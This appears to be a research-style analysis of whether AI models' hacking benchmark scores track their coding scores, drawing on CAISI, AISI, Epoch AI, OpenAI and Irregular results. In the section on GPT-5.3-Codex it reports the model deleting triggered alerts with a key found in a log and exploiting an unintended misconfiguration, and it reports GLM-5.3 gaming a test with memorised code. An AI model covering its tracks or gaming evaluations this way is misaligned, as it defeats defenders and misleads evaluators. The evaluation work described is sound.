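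CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's 32% on CTF-Archive by running the model on a subset of the puzzles and using item response theory to fill in the rest. If the true score were above GLM-5.2's 39.3%, the two models would swap ranks, which would raise CTF-Archive's correlation with PortBench from 0.8 to 0.9 and lower its correlation with SWE-bench Verified from 0.7 to 0.6. CAISI doesn't say which results it used for the estimate. If they included software tests, the estimated cyber score would partly reflect DeepSeek's coding performance.

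GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, puts the five models in nearly the same order as CTF-Archive does (ρ = 0.9). On these figures, science scores predict hacking scores better than scores on either coding test do, even though the subject is unrelated.

That result disappears when two more models are added. CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro also covers Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model. With seven models, CTF-Archive correlates at 0.90 with PortBench, 0.88 with SWE-bench Verified, and 0.85 to 0.88 with GPQA Diamond, depending on how CAISI rounded a score. All the tests correlate about equally well with hacking, so the data show no special link between hacking and coding.

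### The gaps between DeepSeek, Kimi and American models

In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by a similar amount in hacking and on one coding benchmark, but by much less on another. It was 39 points behind on CTF-Archive, which tests hacking, compared with 34 points on PortBench and 7 on SWE-bench Verified, which both test coding.

Results in the other domains suggest that the gap depends more on how much room a test leaves for improvement, and how familiar its questions are, than on the subject. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 33 points behind on ARC-AGI-2, a mostly private set of abstract visual puzzles. It was 5 or 6 points behind on the science tests and at most 3 points behind on the mathematics tests, where both models scored 96% or more. An evaluator who compared only CTF-Archive and SWE-bench Verified would wrongly conclude that DeepSeek was much further behind in hacking than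 in coding.

CAISI gives GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly the same overall ability, and the two models also score almost alike on CTF-Archive (32% each), PortBench (41% and 44%) and SWE-bench Verified (73% and 74%). Their developers are in different countries and used different training methods, yet the models have about the same balance of coding and hacking skill. We would expect this if both skills rise with general ability, although DeepSeek's cyber score is an estimate.

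CAISI's first assessment of DeepSeek, in September 2025, compared three of its models with four American ones. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every test, and CAISI found the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. In December 2025 CAISI added Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI's table includes two cyber tests, Cybench and the vulnerability benchmark CVE-Bench.

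| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 73.5% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 66.7% | 46.9% | 66.7% |
| gpt-oss | 42.2% | 49.5% | 42.6% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5% | 40.0% | 56.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7% | 40.0% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0% | 35.5% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7% | 16.7% | 25.4% |

The correlation between coding and cyber scores depends heavily on the cyber test used. SWE-bench Verified has a rank correlation of 0.89 with CVE-Bench but only 0.56 with Cybench. CVE-Bench correlates more closely with SWE-bench Verified than with Cybench (0.79). CVE-Bench uses real software flaws and SWE-bench uses real bugs, while Cybench uses competition puzzles.

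Cybench and SWE-bench Verified rank the models differently mostly because of gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI that ranks second on Cybench and sixth on SWE-bench Verified. Without it, the correlation rises from 0.56 to 0.93. One model can change the correlation this much because there are only seven. OpenAI may have trained gpt-oss in a way that suits puzzles, or some of its Cybench answers may not reflect skill, given the leaks CAISI found in that benchmark.

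From DeepSeek's R1 to R1-0528, the score rose by 19 points on Cybench, 9 on CVE-Bench and 19 on SWE-bench Verified. From R1-0528 to V3.1, it rose by 5 points on Cybench, 1 on CVE-Bench and 10 on SWE-bench Verified. The update that brought the larger gain in coding also brought the larger gain in hacking, but with only two updates, this would happen half the time by chance. Gains can also be uneven across benchmarks. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 14 points higher than DeepSeek V3.1 on CVE-Bench, 1 point higher on SWE-bench Verified and the same on Cybench.

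### Kimi K3, tested only on hacking

In July 2026 AISI and CAISI together tested Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, before Moonshot released the weights. Limits in how Moonshot hosted the model restricted them to a few cyber tests, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports no software results.

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives an average of 76% for the leading American models. Kimi K3 never reached the most severe level of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps, GLM-5.2 averaged 11 and the leading models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one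 of its ten attempts.

Both tests put Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 and well below the best American models. But CAISI based its estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability only on ExploitBench, so the confidence interval is wider than those of the other models. Relying on that one benchmark would also make a model trained heavily on browser exploits look strong at hacking in general.

An institute's own scores can also change between reports, which limits how far they can be trusted. CAISI's earlier report on GLM-5.2 gave it 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Two weeks later, the joint assessment gave it 24.4%. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large, so the institutes probably changed something in the setup or scoring. A 3-point change hardly matters when two models are 50 points apart, but it could reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

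### How far open-weight models lag behind

The institutes express many of these comparisons as a lag, the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well. If hacking ability closely followed coding ability, the lag should be about the same in both.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It based the new figure on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it tested on 70 narrow cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and on its cyber ranges.

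On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both models were further behind on the range "The Last Ones". GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been the best closed model at the time. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on the range is therefore more than seven months, which is outside AISI's headline figure.

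AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls partway through an attack lacks the hacking skill for the next step or can't keep a long plan going. Difficulty with long plans would probably also affect long coding projects, and would be consistent with GLM-5.2's poor result on PortBench.

Results on ranges can also change abruptly between models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved "Zero Energy", an AISI range with hardened defences, in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A lag measured on one such range can jump by months when a model gets past a single obstacle.

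AISI's cyber lag is close to most estimates of the lag in general ability, but the estimates don't line up exactly:

| Source | What it measures | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | narrow cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI | "The Last Ones" | GLM-5.2 | almost 7 months |
| AISI | "The Last Ones" | DeepSeek V4-Pro | over 7 months |
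| CAISI | cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI | overall ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | overall ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | overall ability | leading open-weight models | about 4 months |

CAISI's figures make GLM-5.2 look closer to the best models in hacking than in general capability, but Epoch AI's figures suggest the opposite. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that on the Cyber ECI, Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scores where the best closed models stood six to seven months earlier. That lag is two to three months longer than the one Epoch AI finds in general capability.

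Some of the difference comes from the choice of tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used two general measures and found open models four months behind on an index of eight benchmarks from the company Artificial Analysis, but up to eight months behind on METR's time horizons. AISI suggests that developers trying to catch up may train harder for well-known benchmarks, or that open models may struggle more with long tasks. Either would make the lag look shorter on a general index of popular benchmarks than on a set of long or unfamiliar hacking tasks.

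Hacking tests can overstate the abilities of open-weight models too. The security company Irregular examined successful runs in which GLM-5.3 looked for flaws planted in open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that memorised code contributed to about 80% of these runs. Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code as well, so the measured lag between open-weight and closed models isn't necessarily too short. It would be if open-weight models relied on memory more.

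The lag also depends on when an evaluator measures it. Closed models made an unusually large jump in hacking in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a model from February, a lag of four months. If no open-weight model matched Mythos Preview until December, the lag would be eight months, even if open-weight models had improved steadily all year. Estimates based on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 may therefore differ only because they were made at different times. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether future open-weight models will repeat the April jump.

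A lag in months also mixes two quantities, the difference in ability and the speed at which the best models improve:

$$\text{lag} = \text{gap in doublings} \times \text{doubling time}$$

A model whose time horizon is half as long as the best model's is one doubling behind. That gap is a lag of eight months if the best models' horizon doubles every eight months, and four months if it doubles every four. Equal lags in coding and hacking therefore mean equal gaps in ability only if both skills are improving at the same speed.

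The same formula makes it harder to interpret the fall in AISI's estimate of the cyber lag from 6–10 months to 4–7. AISI first estimated that the cyber horizon doubled every 8 months and later revised this to 4.7 months. If the doubling time fell between the two lag measurements, the gap went from 0.75–1.25 doublings to about 0.85–1.5, and open-weight models didn't catch up. But AISI's revised estimate covers the whole period since late 2024, so the doubling time may have been 4.7 months throughout. In that case, the gap shrank from about 1.3–2.1 doublings to 0.85–1.5.

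## Scores that developers report from release to release

AI companies test each new model themselves and publish many of the results, including some for models that AISI and CAISI haven't tested. Readers can use these results to check whether one company's coding and hacking scores rise at the same releases. But the companies choose the tests, change them between releases and sell the models they are testing.

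### How OpenAI measures hacking

OpenAI publishes a system card with each major model. The company studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm, concluded that they all required the same three skills, and now has a test for each skill.

OpenAI uses professional-level capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles to test whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses. Each puzzle requires at least two exploitation steps in a row, and the model works on a Linux computer with common hacking tools.

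OpenAI tests consistency with CVE-Bench, a public set of 40 web applications with known flaws. According to Epoch AI, a model solves a task by achieving any one of eight outcomes, such as accessing files or gaining extra privileges. OpenAI had technical trouble with six of the applications and runs the other 34. The model gets neither the source code nor a description of the flaw, so it has to probe the application from outside. It gets three attempts per task, or 102 in a full evaluation, and OpenAI reports the average success rate.

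OpenAI built its own cyber ranges to test whole attacks. It scores each scenario at pass@16 and reports the share that a model passes.

OpenAI has changed these tests several times since early 2025:

| Date | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | First cyber ranges; last model on the original CTF set |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | "Refactored" CTF set with newer puzzles and without trivial ones |
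| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Range scenarios increase from 2 to 5 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Four new range scenarios, one removed; pass or fail on each scenario over 16 attempts |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Four new range scenarios, for a total of 15; one repaired |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | New test of long vulnerability research, called VulnLMP |

These changes can lower a model's score even though the model stays the same. In November 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed six of eight scenarios (75%) and partly solved a seventh by exploiting an unintended misconfiguration. In February 2026, OpenAI gave the same model 60%, because it failed all four new scenarios and the one it had partly solved before.

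The two CTF sets don't form one series either. o3 and earlier models have scores on the original set, and GPT-5 and later models have scores on the refactored one, so Epoch AI treats them as separate benchmarks. Joining them in one chart would make a change in task difficulty look like a change in model ability.

### Five OpenAI models on one coding test and three hacking tests

Models with "Codex" in their names are versions that OpenAI trains further for programming. The table compares five successive OpenAI models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the command-line test described earlier, and on three measures of hacking. The coding scores come from OpenAI's launch posts, and the range scores come from its system cards. The last two columns come from Irregular, which tests OpenAI's models before release.

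| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | OpenAI's cyber ranges | Irregular, network attacks | Irregular, vulnerability research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.2% | 47% | 100% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.0% | 53% | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 77.3% | 80% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.1% | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.7% | 93% | 98% | 92% |

Terminal-Bench and OpenAI's ranges rank the five models in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. Two unrelated tests would agree this way by chance one time in 120. Release dates can't fully explain the match, because GPT-5.4 came out after GPT-5.3-Codex and scored lower on both tests. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.3-Codex on CVE-Bench.

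A small change in either score could undo this match, though. GPT-5.4 trails GPT-5.3-Codex by about two of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks and by one range scenario, Firewall Evasion. A model that solves a scenario in 5% of attempts has a 56% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. If OpenAI repeated the 16 attempts with the same model, the pass or fail result would change about half the time.

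The perfect order also depends on leaving out GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It passed nine of the 15 scenarios, more than either GPT-5.2 model, but OpenAI described GPT-5.2-Codex, released a month later, as the best model on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Adding GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would lower the correlation to 0.94 or 0.83, depending on whether it scored above or below GPT-5.2 on Terminal-Bench.

Irregular's results don't support the link. Terminal-Bench has a rank correlation of −0.1 with Irregular's network attack tests and 0 with its vulnerability research tests. GPT-5.2 is the weakest of the five models on Terminal-Bench, but it has the best score on network attacks and the second-best on vulnerability research.

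Irregular also changed its testing between releases. It used a subset of its puzzles each time, with six hard ones in November 2025 and five for GPT-5.4. It ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's Codex software and the two GPT-5.2 models in its own scaffold. These differences may have changed the models' ranking, but they affect the figures for OpenAI's models no more than OpenAI's own changes do. The disagreement suggests that "hacking ability" in these tables depends heavily on who built the test.

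The choice of coding test matters as much. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) reports SWE-bench Pro scores of 55.6% for GPT-5.2, 56.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 56.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex. An institute that used SWE-bench Pro as its early warning would have seen scores rise 1.2 points while the cyber range score rose from 47% to 80%.

### Reading the releases step by step

The largest early gains in hacking came with coding models. Of the four cyber range scenarios that OpenAI ran on all its models in late 2025, GPT-5 passed none, while GPT-5-Codex, the coding model based on it, passed two. GPT-5.1 passed one, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was based on it, passed all four.

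GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's coding scores rose much less. OpenAI described the model's CVE-Bench result as significantly better than previous models' results, but reported only "modest improvement" on its tests of AI research skill, which included freelance programming jobs and real changes to OpenAI's own code.

OpenAI attributes much of the hacking gain to compaction, a technique that lets a model continue a task after it has filled its context window (the text it can take in at once). Hacking tools produce long logs that fill the window quickly, so a model without compaction often has to stop before it has explored enough paths. OpenAI allowed up to ten context windows per task.

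Irregular tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max without making full use of compaction and found it similar to GPT-5 or slightly weaker. The newer model solved nine of 17 medium puzzles and none of six hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 medium puzzles and one hard one. The jump OpenAI measured therefore probably came largely from the ability to work for longer, not from new knowledge of security. Long coding projects need the same ability, so work on a coding product can also raise hacking scores.

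The next release raised only some of the hacking scores. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2-Codex had the company's best CTF result so far, again partly because of compaction. It passed eight cyber range scenarios, one fewer than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

With GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the two kinds of score rose together on some tests and not on others:

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
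|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 64.0% | 77.3% |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs) | 76.0% | 81.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 56.4% | 56.8% |
| Cyber ranges | 53% | 80% |
| CVE-Bench | 87% | 90% |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a desktop computer) | 38.2% | 64.7% |

The two largest gains are on the cyber ranges and on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark that involves neither hacking nor programming. Both require a model to operate a computer over many steps, so the gains fit a general improvement in long, tool-based work better than a specific link between coding and hacking.

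In OpenAI's tests, coding and cyber scores moved in opposite directions with GPT-5.4. It did slightly better than earlier models on Monorepo-Bench, an internal test of whether a model can reproduce real changes to a large OpenAI codebase, but slightly worse than GPT-5.3-Codex on the cyber ranges and CVE-Bench. Irregular's results again differ from OpenAI's. GPT-5.4 solved five of the 11 challenges on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of complete attacks, and GPT-5.3-Codex solved none.

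Almost every score rose with GPT-5.5. Scores increased by 7.6 points on Terminal-Bench and by 4.6 points, from 68.5% to 73.1%, on OpenAI's internal Expert-SWE coding test. The model passed 14 of the 15 ranges, up from 11, and solved seven CyScenarioBench challenges. OpenAI also published AISI's results on expert puzzles, which GPT-5.5 solved in 66.7% of single attempts, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4. Four evaluators found GPT-5.5 better than its predecessors at hacking, but CAISI's security experts saw only a marginal gain over GPT-5.3-Codex when they worked with the model directly.

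### GPT-5.3-Codex and the "High" classification

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, defines a "High" level of cyber capability. A model at this level removes existing bottlenecks to cyberattacks by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first that OpenAI launched as High in cyber. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the classification as a precaution. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level, but could no longer rule it out because the model passed the thresholds on all three cyber tests. OpenAI considers passing them necessary but not sufficient for that level.

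The change from GPT-5.2-Codex was small on two of the three tests. OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex fell short because it wasn't consistent enough, and the company uses CVE-Bench to test consistency. The difference between the CVE-Bench scores, 87% and 90%, is about three of 102 runs and could easily be chance. OpenAI saw no material change on the CTF set. The strongest evidence of a jump is from the ranges, where the newer model passed 12 scenarios instead of eight.

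The range result also needed checking by hand. In a scenario about evading a network's defences, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alerts and lost access to the flag. It then found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts, and retrieved the flag. After OpenAI closed this gap, the model failed the scenario. Without the manual check, its score would have been 87% instead of 80%.

OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex its most capable model at both agentic coding and hacking. Yet the system card shows little progress on some kinds of software work. The model performed about as well as GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.2 on Monorepo-Bench, and OpenAI ruled out that it had reached the High level for AI self-improvement, which OpenAI defines as matching a good mid-career research engineer. A government that relied on Monorepo-Bench would have had no warning that OpenAI was about to raise its cyber classification.

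### Anthropic's models

Anthropic has fewer release-to-release steps with comparable scores, and the table shows two of them. The hacking scores come from Anthropic, the CyberGym leaderboard and Irregular's CyScenarioBench. The coding scores come from CAISI.

| Step | Hacking | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview | Cybench 100% → 100%; CyberGym 74% → 83.1% | SWE-bench Verified 79% → 89.6%; PortBench 60% → 80.1% |
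| Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Opus 4.8 | CyScenarioBench 29.2% → 16.6% | SWE-bench Verified 89.6% → 87.1%; PortBench 80.1% → 60.7% |

Cybench scores had no room to rise with Mythos Preview, but scores on CyberGym and both coding tests rose. The odds of success increased 1.7-fold on CyberGym and 2.3-fold on SWE-bench Verified. If CyberGym's maximum score is 95%, as Epoch AI assumes, its gain becomes 2.0-fold, about the same as the gain on SWE-bench Verified. But scores on CyberGym and SWE-bench Verified were both near their maximums, and gains on newer exploit tests were much larger.

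Opus 4.8 came out after Mythos Preview but is less capable. Its success rate on complete attacks was little more than half that of Mythos Preview. Its PortBench score was also much lower, while its SWE-bench Verified score was only 2.5 points lower. The PortBench result suggests that Opus 4.8 was behind in coding as well as hacking, whereas a comparison of CyScenarioBench with SWE-bench Verified alone would suggest that it had nearly kept up in coding and was much weaker only at hacking.

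On CyberGym, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1%, below the 74% for Opus 4.6. The 74% is a revised score that Epoch AI took from a note in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7. Using the Opus 4.6 score from an older table could therefore give a different gap between the two models.

Mythos 5 scored 83.8% on CyberGym, less than a point above Mythos Preview, and 36.7% on CyScenarioBench, a gain of 7.5 points. Anthropic calls the improvement in cyber modest, but on CyberGym alone it would look close to zero.

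SCONE-Bench, the Ethereum benchmark that Anthropic scores at pass@8, contains 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. It mainly measures how much money a model steals in simulation. A few valuable contracts can dominate that total, so Epoch AI uses the percentage of contracts exploited instead. Mythos Preview exploited every contract, so this test is also at its ceiling.

### Google and Meta

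There is too little data on Google's and Meta's models to tell whether cyber and coding skills rise together. Epoch AI's pool of cyber benchmarks includes one score from a Google safety report and one from a Meta safety report, both zeros on CyScenarioBench. GPT-5.3-Codex also scored zero on that benchmark but passed 80% of OpenAI's ranges, so a zero there doesn't mean a model can't hack.

OpenAI's launch table for GPT-5.5 includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's next model, but with no CyberGym score. Its 68.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is close to the 69.4% of Claude Opus 4.7. The three models with scores on both tests rank in the same order on each, with GPT-5.5 first, GPT-5.4 second and Opus 4.7 third. Two unrelated tests would rank three models in the same order by chance one time in six.

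### Whether better coding caused the hacking gains

In *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (December 2025), OpenAI wrote that general improvements in its models "also translate to capability jumps in specialized domains such as cybersecurity". It pointed to three sharp rises on its CTF test, with GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex. All three are coding models, which seems to show that training for coding improves hacking.

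OpenAI's figures weaken that reading. GPT-5.2 scored 67.7% on the CTF challenges and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 67.4%. Further training for coding therefore did not measurably change the CTF score, and the December rise probably came from something the two models share. OpenAI's statement is also about general improvement rather than coding in particular, and it is an observation from a product launch, not an experimental result.

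Seven weeks later, OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model that it had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". The hacking gains of OpenAI's models from that release on therefore can't be attributed entirely to better coding. The word "first" suggests that earlier models improved without this kind of training, but OpenAI may have trained them on other security tasks, such as CTF puzzles or exploit writing, and outsiders can't check.

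The direct training had no clear effect on Irregular's results. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 72% on vulnerability research, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 80% for GPT-5.2. Either the training had little effect, or it helped with kinds of flaws that Irregular's puzzles don't cover.

A developer can also raise hacking scores on purpose. OpenAI built GPT-5.5-Cyber on top of GPT-5.5 for security professionals. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that it scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5, and 85.6% on CyberGym, compared with 81.8%. Some of the difference could come from fewer refusals rather than greater skill. Still, the two models share a base and differ by about 14 points on ExploitGym, so general ability doesn't fully determine the score.

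OpenAI has continued to report the two skills together. In August 2026, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced "significant advancements in agentic coding and cybersecurity" in the upcoming Astra model. A month later, its *Safety overview* (2026) placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical, the level above High. OpenAI didn't say that one advance caused the other.

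These statements are self-reports from a company with mixed motives. The company looks less responsible for the risk if hacking ability is a by-product of progress. But a company that sells security tools also has reason to advertise that it trained a model for security work. The statements are most useful where they go against the company's interest or give a detail that others can test, such as the role of compaction.

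### What developers leave out

Developers decide which scores to publish, and this can make coding and hacking appear to rise together when neither does. Suppose a company has five coding tests and five hacking tests, and its new model is no better than the old one at either skill. Each test then shows a gain about half the time by chance. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one test of each kind shows a gain is

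$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{2^5}\right)^2 \approx 0.94$$

The company could nearly always publish a gain in both skills.

Dropping saturated tests, as Anthropic did with CyberGym, has a similar effect because it removes the flat stretches of scores from the published record and leaves the steep ones. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on its high-school and university CTF puzzles, and didn't run the professional ones on GPT-5.5 Pro because GPT-5.5 had already saturated them.

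The scoring rule can also hide or reveal a gain. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its launch post reported a CTF score of 77.6%, up from 67.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but the system card published the same day reported that the two models matched. The number of attempts may explain the difference. The system card uses pass@12, and the launch post doesn't state its rule. If a model's success rate on a puzzle rises from 20% to 40% per attempt, its pass@12 rises only from 93% to 99.8%.

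The choice of test can change the result even more. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post that relays OpenAI's figures, gives Astra 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on an edition labelled June–August 2026. Familiarity with older flaws may explain part of the difference, or the newer edition may be harder. OpenAI also measured Astra's highest hacking scores without the safeguards in the public version, so they apply to a model that ordinary customers can't use.

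System cards are probably less selective than launch posts, because OpenAI needs the same three cyber tests each time to decide how to classify a model, while launch posts have no such requirement. That is why GPT-5.4's lower score on the cyber range is public.

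## Models whose cyber scores depart from their general scores

A system card can show that a model's hacking and coding scores rose at the same release, but not whether hacking improved more than general progress would predict. The residual, which is the hacking score minus the score predicted from general ability, measures this.

If hacking ability were only a by-product of general ability, each model's residual would be a small measurement error, unrelated to who built the model or which kind of hacking test it took. A large residual on several independent tests would be evidence that something else matters, such as deliberate training on security. As explained earlier, the rise in scores that all models share can't provide this evidence.

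Noise also produces outliers. If the residuals of 20 models are pure noise with a standard deviation of two months of progress, the largest will still average about 3.7 months. A model that attracts attention because it stands out therefore needs a larger residual to be surprising than one picked in advance.

### How Epoch AI builds the Cyber ECI

Epoch AI's Cyber ECI gives each model a single hacking score. Epoch AI builds its coding and mathematics indices by selecting the relevant tests from its general index. That index contains almost no hacking tests, so building the Cyber ECI takes an extra step.

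Epoch AI first fits the general benchmarks and 34 added cyber benchmarks together. The fit estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and slope α for each benchmark, using the logistic curve described earlier. This puts hacking tests and general tests on one scale. Epoch AI then fixes the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes, drops every score that isn't from a hacking test, and estimates each model's capability again. Apart from a small term that discourages extreme values, it looks for the C that minimises

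$$\sum_{b\,\in\,\text{cyber}} \left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C-D_b)}} - s_b\right)^2$$

where s is the model's actual score on benchmark b. To get a 90% interval, Epoch AI repeats the fit on 2,000 resampled sets of results. A model needs scores on at least two hacking tests to get an index value.

Saturated tests have little influence on the result because the logistic curve is almost flat near the maximum score. The newest models' values therefore depend mostly on the few hard tests they have taken.

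In June 2026 Epoch AI described the index as a collection of about fifteen benchmarks. The larger figure of 34 is probably the same collection counted differently, since the total is exactly 34 when AISI's four puzzle tiers and two ranges, and OpenAI's two CTF sets and 15 private range scenarios, are all counted separately. Only OpenAI's models have published scores on those 15 scenarios, so an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model can get their Cyber ECI values from largely different tests.

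Like Epoch AI's other domain indices, the Cyber ECI can show a one-off jump but not whether hacking has improved faster than coding over several years, because Epoch AI rescales each index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. If hacking ability had grown twice as fast as general ability between those two models, both indices would still show a gain of 20 points.

### Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and the general trend

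Epoch AI fitted a straight line to Cyber ECI values since early 2025 and calculated how many months each model was ahead of or behind it. Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April 2026, was about 7 months ahead (90% interval 3 to 13 months), scoring roughly what the line predicted for November. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies' claims, argued that Mythos was not far off the general trend. We can check this against the general index, which has no score for Mythos Preview but has one for Claude Fable 5, the public version of the Mythos model. Fable 5 was released in June and is covered in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

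According to Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, the best general scores have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or 1.2 points a month. Fable 5 scored 162.5 when the trend stood at 162.0, so it was about two weeks ahead. If Mythos Preview was already as capable as Fable 5 in April, it was 3 points ahead of the trend, or about two and a half months. That probably overstates its lead, because Fable 5 had two more months of development. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 when the trend stood at 160.1, so it was about a month behind.

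| Model | Ahead of the cyber trend | Ahead of the general trend |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 months | at most about 2.5 months, judging by Fable 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 months | −1.2 months |

Marcus's point therefore holds for general ability, but it doesn't refute Epoch AI's result about hacking, because a model can be on the trend for general scores and well above the trend for cyber scores.

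The table also weakens the case that Mythos Preview was special. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are both at least four months further ahead in hacking than in general ability. Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 4 months in hacking and by up to 3.7 months in general ability, so greater general ability could explain most of its lead in hacking. The two models seem to share the departure from the general trend, and they came from different companies within three weeks of each other. This suggests an industry-wide cause, such as more training on security tasks or better handling of long ones.

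The two trend lines are not quite comparable. The general line follows only models that set a new record when they came out. If the cyber line also includes weaker models, it is lower, and every leading model will look further ahead in hacking than it is. This doesn't affect the difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but that difference is uncertain because their intervals overlap between 3 and 5 months.

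Mythos Preview's lead also varies by type of test. Most of its rise in the Cyber ECI comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and SCONE-Bench, which uses Ethereum contracts. AISI likewise reported "continued improvement" on CTF puzzles but "significant improvement" on multi-step attacks. The dispute became harder to follow because some evaluators tested an earlier, weaker version of the model that performed close to GPT-5.5.

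### Building exploits and finding flaws

Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was much better at both finding and exploiting flaws. The Cyber ECI supports the claim about exploiting them. Epoch AI looked outside benchmarks for evidence on the claim about finding them, and the results are mixed.

The strongest evidence for a jump is the number of flaws software makers recorded. In April 2026, 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more flaws rated High or Critical than their 2025 baseline, and in May 262% more. Many of these organisations had access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, judged the model as good as elite human researchers, although the model found no new classes of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said models including Mythos Preview did a year's worth of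 security testing in under three weeks.

But Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits for running the models, and more searches usually turn up more flaws. A model that spots a particular flaw in only 2% of attempts will find it at least once in 100 attempts 87% of the time. The rise in recorded flaws could therefore come from a better model or from many more searches. The organisations also had free access, which may bias their reports.

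Some evidence suggests that older models could have found many of the same flaws. The security company AISLE claims that even small open models recognised several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw in code that someone has already pointed to is easier than finding it in a large codebase, so this is weaker evidence than it first appears.

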